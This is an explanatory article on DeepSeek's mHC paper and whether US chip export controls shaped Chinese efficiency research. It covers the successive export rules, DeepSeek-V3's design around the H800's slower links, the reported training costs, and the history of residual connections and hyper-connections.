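# DeepSeek's mHC paper and US chip export controls: what it says about efficiency research in China

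## Background: what US rules restricted by the end of 2025, and what efficiency means

The founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. The company develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and publishes their parameters for anyone to download.

On 31 December 2025, DeepSeek published *mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, a paper that proposes a different way of connecting the layers of an AI model. News coverage in the following weeks presented the paper as part of a Chinese effort to train models cheaply while the United States restricts sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The paper doesn't mention any chip model, training cost or export rule, so any link to the restrictions has to rest on other evidence.

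### What training a model uses up

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training starts with random parameters. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce that error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this until the model has processed trillions of tokens.

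The measure of error is the training loss. For N tokens, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all tokens before *i*)

A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). Researchers usually compare two designs by their losses after the same amount of training, and a difference in the second decimal place can be a worthwhile improvement.

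The model consists of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a layer receives a long list of numbers, calculates an update to it and passes the updated list to the next layer. DeepSeek's recent models are also mixtures of experts (MoE), meaning that many of their layers contain a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Most parameters are therefore unused for any given token, which saves arithmetic, but all of them still have to be stored.

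Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × (parameters in use per token) × (number of tokens). For each token, a parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 10 billion parameters, all in use, trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

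Memory capacity matters because the chips must hold the parameters, the pending adjustments and the optimiser's running averages, which together commonly take 16 bytes per parameter. The 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs 160 gigabytes for these, twice what one Nvidia H100 holds, plus space for the intermediate results of each layer.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.35 terabytes of memory traffic per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A step that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time. Multiplying large matrices can exceed that ratio. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers falls far below it, because each addition reads four bytes and writes two.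 A change to a model can therefore slow training even if it adds almost nothing to the FLOP count.

Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips send data to one another. Large training runs use thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results and parameter adjustments. An MoE model adds to the traffic when a token's experts sit on different chips. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's bandwidth in each direction as 450 gigabytes per second within a group of eight chips, but only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second to the network outside. Nvidia's headline figure for the link within the group, 900 gigabytes per second, counts both directions, as did the 2022 US export rule.

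These determine how much time, energy and money a job takes. If H100s ran the example above at 40% of their peak speed, the job would take about 421,000 chip-hours, or nine days on 2,000 chips. At the H100's rated maximum of 700 watts, the chips alone would use up to 295 megawatt-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost roughly $840,000, excluding salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

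### Four things that "efficiency" can mean

Articles about AI often use the word efficiency for achievements that differ in what they save and for whom.

One kind of efficiency is reaching the same quality with fewer FLOPs. For example, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token can match a conventional model that takes several times as many FLOPs to train.

A lab can instead use the same number of FLOPs and get a better model. This is the same improvement, measured as lower loss rather than less compute. Researchers convert between the two with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old design would need to match the new one's loss. A lab that takes the improvement as quality still uses as many chips and as much electricity as before. Reporting such a result as a cut in cost or energy assumes that the lab would stop at the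 old level of quality, which labs rarely do.

Efficiency can also mean getting more out of the chips one already has. The usual measure is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work. Raising it from 40% to 50% shortens a run by a fifth without changing the model's FLOP count or its loss. Most of the work consists of keeping data moving, for instance by sending one batch of results between chips while the chips calculate the next. Slow memory and slow links therefore lower utilisation, and clever engineering can partly make up for them.

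The last meaning of efficiency is how few resources a finished model needs to answer its users. A model can take a lot of resources to train but few to run, or the reverse. The chips must read every parameter in use from memory again for each new token, so when the model serves few users at a time, its speed tends to depend more on memory bandwidth than on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

A single design change can make a model learn more from the same amount of compute but also slow each training step. Suppose a new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, but its extra memory traffic adds 10% to the time of every training step (its training overhead). The net gain in chip time is then 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.09. This 9% improvement is less than half of the 20% we would expect judging by the loss curve alone.

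Labs everywhere want all four. Even an American company with a hundred thousand of the newest chips gains from a lower loss at the same compute, so a Chinese method's efficiency is weak evidence that export controls prompted it. The evidence would be stronger if the resource the method saves closely matched the one the rules withheld. That resource changed several times between 2022 and 2025.

### What each rule limited

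The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for export to China. Its main measure of arithmetic performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Since October 2023 the rules have called this "total processing performance". The table lists it for five Nvidia chips, calculated from their 16-bit speeds. The A100, H100 and H200 figures come from Alpha One Index, and the H800 and H20 figures are based on commonly quoted data-sheet values.

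| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOPs per second) | Processing performance (speed × bits) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 (for China, 2023) | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 (for China, after October 2023) | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 |

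The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), dates from 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had both a processing performance of 4,800 or more and a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. These thresholds closely match the A100, then two years old, which has a processing performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau would presume that most applications should be denied.

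The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by lowering either number. It kept the H100's arithmetic speed and memory, cut the interconnect from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the new chip in China as the H800. Chinese labs with H800s had the same arithmetic speed per chip as American labs with H100s, but slower communication between chips. DeepSeek designed its V3 model, released in December 2024, around that limit.

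A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some chips below the old limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, it announced that it would no longer use interconnect bandwidth as a test. From November 2023 a data-centre chip fell into the strictest class if its total processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. Performance density is roughly total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau added it so that buyers could not reach the same total by combining a larger number of small, equally advanced chips. A lower class covered data-centre chips somewhat below these limits, which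 sellers could export to China only after notifying the Bureau and waiting for an answer.

The H800's processing performance of 15,824 was more than three times the main limit, so Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis described the H20 and related chips as right at the limits for both peak performance and density. The lower class began at a processing performance of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 has a performance of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, so it narrowly avoided both conditions.

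As a result, the H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it kept the full 900 gigabytes per second of interconnect and had faster memory than the H100. The training run from the earlier example, nine days on 2,000 H100s, would take about 59 days on 2,000 H20s at the same utilisation. The H20 was good for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more. Its main limit was arithmetic speed, whereas the H800's was communication between chips. The rules applied to new sales and transfers, so labs could keep using H800s they had bought before the change, and a Chinese lab in 2024 might own both kinds.

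In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in nearly every AI accelerator. The requirement covered stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. The Bureau reasoned that a fast processor cannot use its full capability without memory of matching speed, the bottleneck described above.

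This rule did not apply to the H20, because it covered only memory sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor stayed under the limits for finished chips. The Bureau said it wanted to slow the development of China's own AI chips, which relied on imported memory. Huawei's Ascend family is the most important of these. The rule affected labs like DeepSeek indirectly, through the supply of domestic alternatives to Nvidia.

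On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to the company's securities filing. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The October 2023 limits had not restricted either kind of bandwidth, and the H20 was strong in both. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on the affected stock and orders, Nellis and Freifeld wrote in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, and the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

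The restriction lasted about four months. In late July, as part of a trade truce with China, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune (2025). It began granting licences in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they published no regulation requiring this. Nvidia's sales under these licences came to only about $60 million.

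### The H200, and China's own block

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The think tank IFP says the H200 has the full H100 processor but different memory, with six stacks of a newer type instead of five. IFP also says both chips have almost ten times the processing performance that the rules currently allow. That ratio matches the 1,600 limit, which applies only to dense chips. Both chips have 3.3 times the performance allowed under the 4,800 limit. By either measure, the announcement offered Chinese buyers a class of chip that the rules had kept from them since 2022.

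The legal text came five weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, kept the licence requirement, but officials would now decide case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800, is below both limits. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments there would not exceed half of what they had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before it left the country. Chips entering the United States for this inspection were also subject to a 25% import tariff, which is how the government would collect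 its share.

When DeepSeek published the mHC paper on 31 December, the US had promised to allow H200 sales to China but had not yet issued a rule permitting them. Chinese labs had the chips they had bought earlier, whatever they could rent or obtain by other routes, and domestic chips. In principle they could also buy H20s under licence, but the Chinese government had in effect blocked those purchases from around August 2025, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (January 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

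China treated the H200 the same way. In the week Washington formally approved its export, Chinese customs authorities told their agents not to let the chip into the country, and officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. Reuters reported this from anonymous sources, one of whom called the wording "basically a ban for now". They knew of no official reason. Beijing may have wanted to protect the market for Chinese chipmakers or keep a bargaining tool for talks with Washington, or it may not have made up its mind; officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities. Chinese companies wanted the chip and had ordered more than two million, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each.

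From this point, a Chinese lab's shortage of Nvidia chips was partly caused by its own government, which complicates any account that attributes the lab's research choices to American rules alone. In late February 2026, a US export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

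## 2023 to 2025: how DeepSeek-V3 was designed around a restricted chip

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the clearest known case of a US chip rule affecting a model's design. Nvidia had slowed the links between its H800 chips to comply with the October 2022 rule, and much of V3's engineering reduces the traffic between chips or hides the time it takes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), states that the H800 has a slower link "for regulatory compliance" and lists the design choices they made to cope with it, but the mHC paper contains no such statement.

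V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### A slower link inside each machine

The training cluster consisted of 256 machines with eight H800s each. Inside a machine, the chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. On the H800, NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, less than half the H100's speed, and DeepSeek could use about 160. Between machines, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, or about 40 in practice. The H100 is no faster between machines, so the H800 was at a disadvantage only when exchanging data within a machine.

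The bandwidth cut changed how DeepSeek divided the model among its chips. Labs often use tensor parallelism, which splits each large matrix across the chips of one machine so that every chip calculates part of the result. The chips must combine their partial results in every layer, which works well only if the link between them is fast. Zhao and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient. This choice follows more directly from the export rule than any other in V3, because an H100 would have carried the same traffic more than twice as fast.

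Because DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold more data. DeepSeek made room by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later, and by moving a running average of the parameters to the machine's ordinary memory. In place of tensor parallelism, it divided the model's layers into 16 successive stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight machines. A token therefore often has to cross the slow InfiniBand network to reach experts in several other machines.

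### At most four machines per token

In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a routing component selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each machine holds 32 of the 256, four on each chip. DeepSeek limited the routing so that a token's eight experts sit on at most four machines.

A token entering such a layer consists of 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek sends them in an 8-bit format, so one copy of the token is about 7 kilobytes and takes roughly 0.18 microseconds (*t*) to send over InfiniBand at 40 gigabytes per second. If the eight experts are on eight different machines, sending the token to all of them takes 8*t*. DeepSeek sends only one copy to each machine, where a chip passes it over NVLink to any other chip that needs it. The InfiniBand time is therefore *Mt* for experts on *M* machines, and the limit of four machines reduces the maximum from 8*t* to 4*t*.

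For a batch of 4,096 tokens on one chip, the outgoing data for a single layer falls from 235 to 117 megabytes, and the sending time from 5.9 to 2.9 milliseconds. The experts' results return in a 16-bit format, which doubles the bytes, so the full round trip falls from about 17.6 to 8.8 milliseconds. (This ignores any experts on the token's own machine, which need no InfiniBand at all.)

That comparison uses the worst case, though. If the router picked eight experts at random, some would share a machine, and the token would visit about 5.3 machines on average. Sending one copy per machine would therefore cut the number of copies from 8 to 5.3 even without the limit. The limit only cuts it further to 4, a reduction of about a quarter.

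The four-machine limit also changes what the model computes. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest sums, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts on them. As a result, a token sometimes misses an expert it would otherwise have used. V3 learned its parameters under this limit, whereas avoiding tensor parallelism only affected how DeepSeek ran the training.

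DeepSeek presents the four-machine limit as a response to the H800's two link speeds, but the export rule explains only part of it. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy of a token, the slowed NVLink can pass on about 3.2 copies (160 ÷ 50). DeepSeek calculated that a token could therefore use up to 13 experts on four machines in the same communication time. V3 uses eight, an average of two per machine, so NVLink had spare capacity even after Nvidia's cut. The bottleneck was InfiniBand, which the rule had not slowed. An American lab with H100s on the same network could also have saved time with this limit.

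### Hiding the traffic that remained

Even with the limit, communication between machines took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

An H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek used 20 of them, or 15%, for communication during training. These units forwarded tokens from InfiniBand to NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips, so that the traffic would interfere less with the calculations on the other 112 units. They gave up some of the H800's arithmetic capacity, which had not been reduced, to make up for its limited communication capacity. They didn't consider this a good arrangement, and asked chipmakers to build separate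 hardware for communication.

They also wrote a new schedule, DualPipe. Because DeepSeek had divided V3 into 16 stages, a batch of text moves through the chips like work on an assembly line, in small portions called micro-batches. Each micro-batch first goes forward through all the layers to produce predictions, then backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward work of one micro-batch with the backward work of another. It splits the work in each layer into four steps:

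1. attention, in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens
2. sending the tokens to their experts
3. the experts' calculations
4. bringing the results back

While one micro-batch's data is travelling in step 2 or 4, the chip calculates step 1 or 3 for the other. DeepSeek reported that nearly all the communication between experts overlaps with calculation in this way.

DualPipe also feeds in micro-batches from both ends of the line, which reduces the time that chips sit idle while the line fills and empties. Suppose a forward pass through one stage takes 1 unit of time, a backward pass takes 2 (half of it for the weights), and a forward and backward pass that overlap take 3 together. With 16 stages, the formulas in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* give an idle time per chip of 45 units for the conventional schedule, 15 for an earlier schedule called ZB1P, and 14 for DualPipe.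 DualPipe's main advantage over ZB1P in this example is therefore that it hides communication time, which these figures don't include. DualPipe requires the chips to hold two copies of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek had enough memory for this because it had spread the experts over so many chips. DeepSeek later extended the schedule for mHC.

The network between machines also limits how fast V3 can answer a user. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second over InfiniBand, compared with about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. By the time DeepSeek released V3, Chinese labs could not legally import that system, so the export rules denied them a much faster link than the one Nvidia had slowed for the H800.

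### Features that owe less to the H800

Three of V3's best-known features save resources that the H800 had in the same quantity as the H100.

Dividing the model into experts reduces the arithmetic. V3 needs about 250 billion operations to train on each token, a tenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs, because Llama uses all its parameters for every token. But spreading experts over many machines creates the traffic that DeepSeek then had to reduce and hide. A lab designing only for slow links would have had a reason to avoid this approach. Google researchers had also published large mixture-of-experts language models before the first chip rule.

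Latent attention saves memory when the model answers users. A language model stores numbers for every earlier token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and latent attention compresses these numbers. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, this is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. DeepSeek introduced the method in May 2024 with V2, its previous model. It makes serving cheaper on any chip, restricted or not.

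DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Using 8-bit numbers also helps a little with communication, because it halves the data that chips send to the experts. Nvidia's chips of this generation add up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise units at regular intervals. This weakness wasn't specific to the restricted chip, since the H100 had it too.

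American labs may have used 8-bit training before DeepSeek. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, for SemiAnalysis, that leading US labs had used it for some time. But the notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors that Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated in *DeepSeek* include the claim that American labs used 16 bits. Those labs publish little about their training, so it is hard to tell which claim is right.

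All three features still help a lab that has too few chips of any kind, and the rules did limit the number. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept the cluster to just over two thousand. A general shortage of chips is a plausible reason to save arithmetic and memory, though labs with plenty of chips do the same.

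In the newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson argued in January 2025 that all of V3's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and optimised less. (He mistakenly described the H800's weakness as memory bandwidth; its memory is as fast as the H100's.) His argument explains the decision against tensor parallelism and, to some extent, the effort that went into communication between chips, but not the mixture-of-experts design, latent attention or 8-bit training.

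*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected to the broader idea that the controls had caused DeepSeek's efficiency. It pointed out that every leading AI company works on efficiency, and that High-Flyer was optimising its computers for fast trading before the controls existed. CSIS nevertheless accepted that DeepSeek had favoured the kinds of efficiency that suited the H800. The best reading of V3 seems to be that the rule influenced which bottlenecks the engineers worked on, but that they would have worked on efficiency anyway.

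### Did Nvidia help?

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, gave another explanation for V3's efficiency. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he said that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency. In his view, this help let DeepSeek get nearly frontier-level performance out of H800s and so undermined the controls. He based this on records that Nvidia had given the committee. They cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026).

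Moolenaar quoted two passages from the records on this point, one referring to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and the other stating that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Both also appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's description of its own work. An Nvidia employee summarising that public report for colleagues would have produced the same text. The quotations are therefore poor evidence that Nvidia took part in the design, although Bloomberg Government used the word "co-design" in its headline, *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

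Still, Nvidia may well have helped. Chip suppliers usually support large customers, and Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek looked at the time like a legitimate commercial partner that deserved standard technical support. But he named no technique in V3 that came from Nvidia. His other quotations concern what happened to DeepSeek's models afterwards, such as a proposal to package one for Nvidia's business customers.

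### What the $5.6 million paid for

The number of chip-hours that Moolenaar quoted is also the basis of V3's famous cost. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 each:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
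| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

On 2,048 chips, the main training would take 54 days. The hours are consistent with DeepSeek's other figures. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens require 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 386 trillion per second for each chip. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion. This is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak and a smaller share of its 8-bit peak, so the claim doesn't require an implausible speed. However, both the hours and the measured speed come from DeepSeek, and no outsider has measured the run.

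The hourly price is less certain than the number of GPU hours. The Next Platform, a trade publication, wrote in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* that it had no idea whether $2 was the going rate in China. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it didn't pay rent.

DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data. Many news reports in January 2025 still treated it as the cost of developing the model, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. Patel and colleagues compared this reading to mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They noted that latent attention alone had taken a team several months and a lot of chip time to develop. They were confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and estimated that the companies'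 servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. Those sums cover servers also used for trading securities and serving users, so they aren't the cost of V3 either.

DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model it released on 20 January 2025, by training V3 further. The original R1 paper gave no figure for this additional training. In a revised version published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that it took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent.

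### How many chips DeepSeek had

According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. CSIS notes that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many by mid-2022. DeepSeek therefore started in 2023 with an unusually large stock of good chips for experiments.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still described chips as the main constraint. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview from July 2024, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama, but Liang said DeepSeek developed its own architectures because it wanted to build artificial general intelligence, which required "stronger model capability with limited resources".

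Other parts of the interview suggest a weaker connection between chip limits and DeepSeek's design choices. Latent attention began when a young researcher reviewed how attention methods had developed and decided to design an alternative. Liang also said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster without approval, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of chips for experiments.

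In the July 2024 interview, Liang attributed a fourfold gap in the compute needed to Chinese methods. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice the compute of the best foreign ones because their model structures and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. CSIS misreported him as saying that the chip restrictions made Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power, and took this as the penalty for using H800s. DeepSeek was trying to close the gap through research, and better chips would not have closed it.

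Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it had by early 2025. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said it had 50,000 H100s. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, suggested that Wang may have confused the H100 with Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and H20. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek shared about 50,000 Hopper chips with High-Flyer, made up of around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s, and H20s, of which DeepSeek had many more on order.

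Participants in the closed Chinese meeting rejected the figure of 50,000. They said DeepSeek had the 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s from before the ban, and had not bought any chips in violation of the rules, according to Schneider and colleagues. The participants relied on public information, and SemiAnalysis on anonymous industry sources, so neither number is a count. DeepSeek's own statement about a cluster of two thousand chips doesn't establish how many it owns, since a company can have several clusters.

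The H100s are the most contentious part. Nvidia could never legally sell them to China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide them. Industry sources told CSIS that smugglers were bringing in large numbers by early 2024. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips for a new model, and Moolenaar (2025) cited the story in a letter to the Commerce Department.

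The H800's slow link affected any run that used it, so the evidence from V3's design holds however many chips DeepSeek had. The number matters more for the claim that scarcity drove DeepSeek towards new architectures. With the 20,000 H100s and H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate, DeepSeek could have done all of V3's training in about six days and used the rest of the year for experiments. With 3,000 H800s, it would have needed 39 days, and each large experiment would have delayed the next model.

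## September 2024 to December 2025: from ByteDance's hyper-connections to mHC

DeepSeek-V3 kept the standard connection between layers, a design from 2015 that almost every large language model shares. The mHC paper replaces it with a modified form of hyper-connections (HC), which researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, published in September 2024. Hyper-connections lowered the loss in ByteDance's tests, but when DeepSeek tried them in a 27-billion-parameter model, training became unstable. Most of the mHC paper is about fixing that instability while keeping the lower loss.

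### Why layers pass their input on unchanged

A layer calculates an update, *F*(*x*), and adds it to the list of numbers it received, *x*:

*x*(next) = *x* + *F*(*x*)

The residual connection is the path that carries *x* past the calculation, and the residual stream is the running list of numbers. Each layer of a modern language model has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network (the experts, in a mixture-of-experts model). Each sublayer has its own residual connection, so a model with 30 layers has 60 residual connections.

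Researchers at Microsoft introduced residual connections for image recognition, because adding layers to a network could make it worse even on its own training data. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on a standard set of labelled photographs. Without residual connections, the error rate was 27.94% for the shallower network and 28.54% for the deeper one. The deeper network could have at least matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and letting the other 16 pass their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

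A residual connection makes it much easier for a layer to learn to pass its input through unchanged, because *F*(*x*) only has to be zero. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at about 28%. The connections added no parameters.

Three months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, explained why the unchanged path matters so much. If you apply the formula repeatedly, from layer *l* up to a later layer *L*, you get

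*x*(*L*) = *x*(*l*) + the sum of all the updates in between

so the early values reach the later layer intact. Training also sends information the other way. The training program starts from the loss and works back through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each number would have changed the loss. This quantity is the gradient, and with residual connections it follows the rule

gradient at *l* = gradient at *L* × (1 + the effect of the layers in between)

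The 1 comes from the unchanged path, and it gives early layers a usable gradient even when the layers in between contribute almost nothing.

If each connection multiplies *x* by a factor λ before adding the update, the 1 becomes λᵏ over *k* connections. This grows exponentially if λ is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on a network with 54 residual connections. The normal version had an error of 6.61%. Halving *x* at every connection gives a factor of 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the network failed to train properly. When they halved the updates as well, it trained, but with an error of 12.35%.

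They also put a learned transformation on each connection, and the error was 12.22%. This network had more parameters than the normal one and could have learned to leave *x* unchanged, so in principle it was at least as capable, but it was harder to train. Hyper-connections also put learned weights on this path.

### Hyper-connections: several streams instead of one

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addressed a different problem. In most language models the inputs to successive deep layers become very similar, so extra layers add little. Moving the normalisation step, which rescales the numbers, avoids this but weakens the gradient. Both arrangements fix in advance how strongly a layer's input and output count, whereas the ByteDance team let the model learn this.

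A single stream turned out not to be enough for this, so they copied it *n* times at the start of the model. The number of copies, *n*, is the expansion rate. Each sublayer then has three sets of weights:

- *n* read weights, which combine the streams into one input of the normal width
- *n* write weights, which set how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives
- an *n* × *n* table of mixing weights, which set how much of each old stream goes into each new one.

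In DeepSeek's notation, where *X* is a table with one row per stream, the update is

*X*(next) = *H*ʳᵉˢ *X* + (*H*ᵖᵒˢᵗ)ᵀ *F*(*H*ᵖʳᵉ *X*)

Here *H*ᵖʳᵉ contains the read weights, *H*ᵖᵒˢᵗ the write weights and *H*ʳᵉˢ the mixing weights.

For example, two streams might each hold a single number, 3 and 1. With read weights of 1 and 0, the sublayer's input is 3, and its output might be 2. The mixing weights might keep the first stream at 3 and make the new second stream from 20% of the first and 80% of the second, which gives 1.4. Write weights of 1 and 0.5 then add 2 to the first stream and 1 to the second, so the streams end up as 5 and 2.4. After the last layer, the model adds all the streams together and predicts the next token from the result.

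At the start of training, each stream keeps its own content, every write weight is 1, and each sublayer reads from one stream. This makes all the streams identical, so the model behaves like an ordinary residual network. The weights change during training. In the better-performing version, they also depend on the token being processed, so the model calculates new weights for each token at each sublayer.

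The sublayers themselves still work at the normal width, so hyper-connections add very little arithmetic. In ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model, four streams raised the operations per token from 13.36 to 13.38 billion. (The chips do have to move four streams through memory instead of one, which this count leaves out.)

ByteDance trained all its language models on 500 billion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text depended on the expansion rate as follows:

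| Design | Loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 2.811 | 62.5 |
| Hyper-connections, *n* = 1 | 2.819 | 62.3 |
| *n* = 2 | 2.802 | 63.0 |
| *n* = 4 | 2.781 | 63.8 |
| *n* = 8 | 2.778 | 62.8 |

Learned weights on a single stream made the model slightly worse, and going from four streams to eight gained almost nothing. DeepSeek later used four as well.

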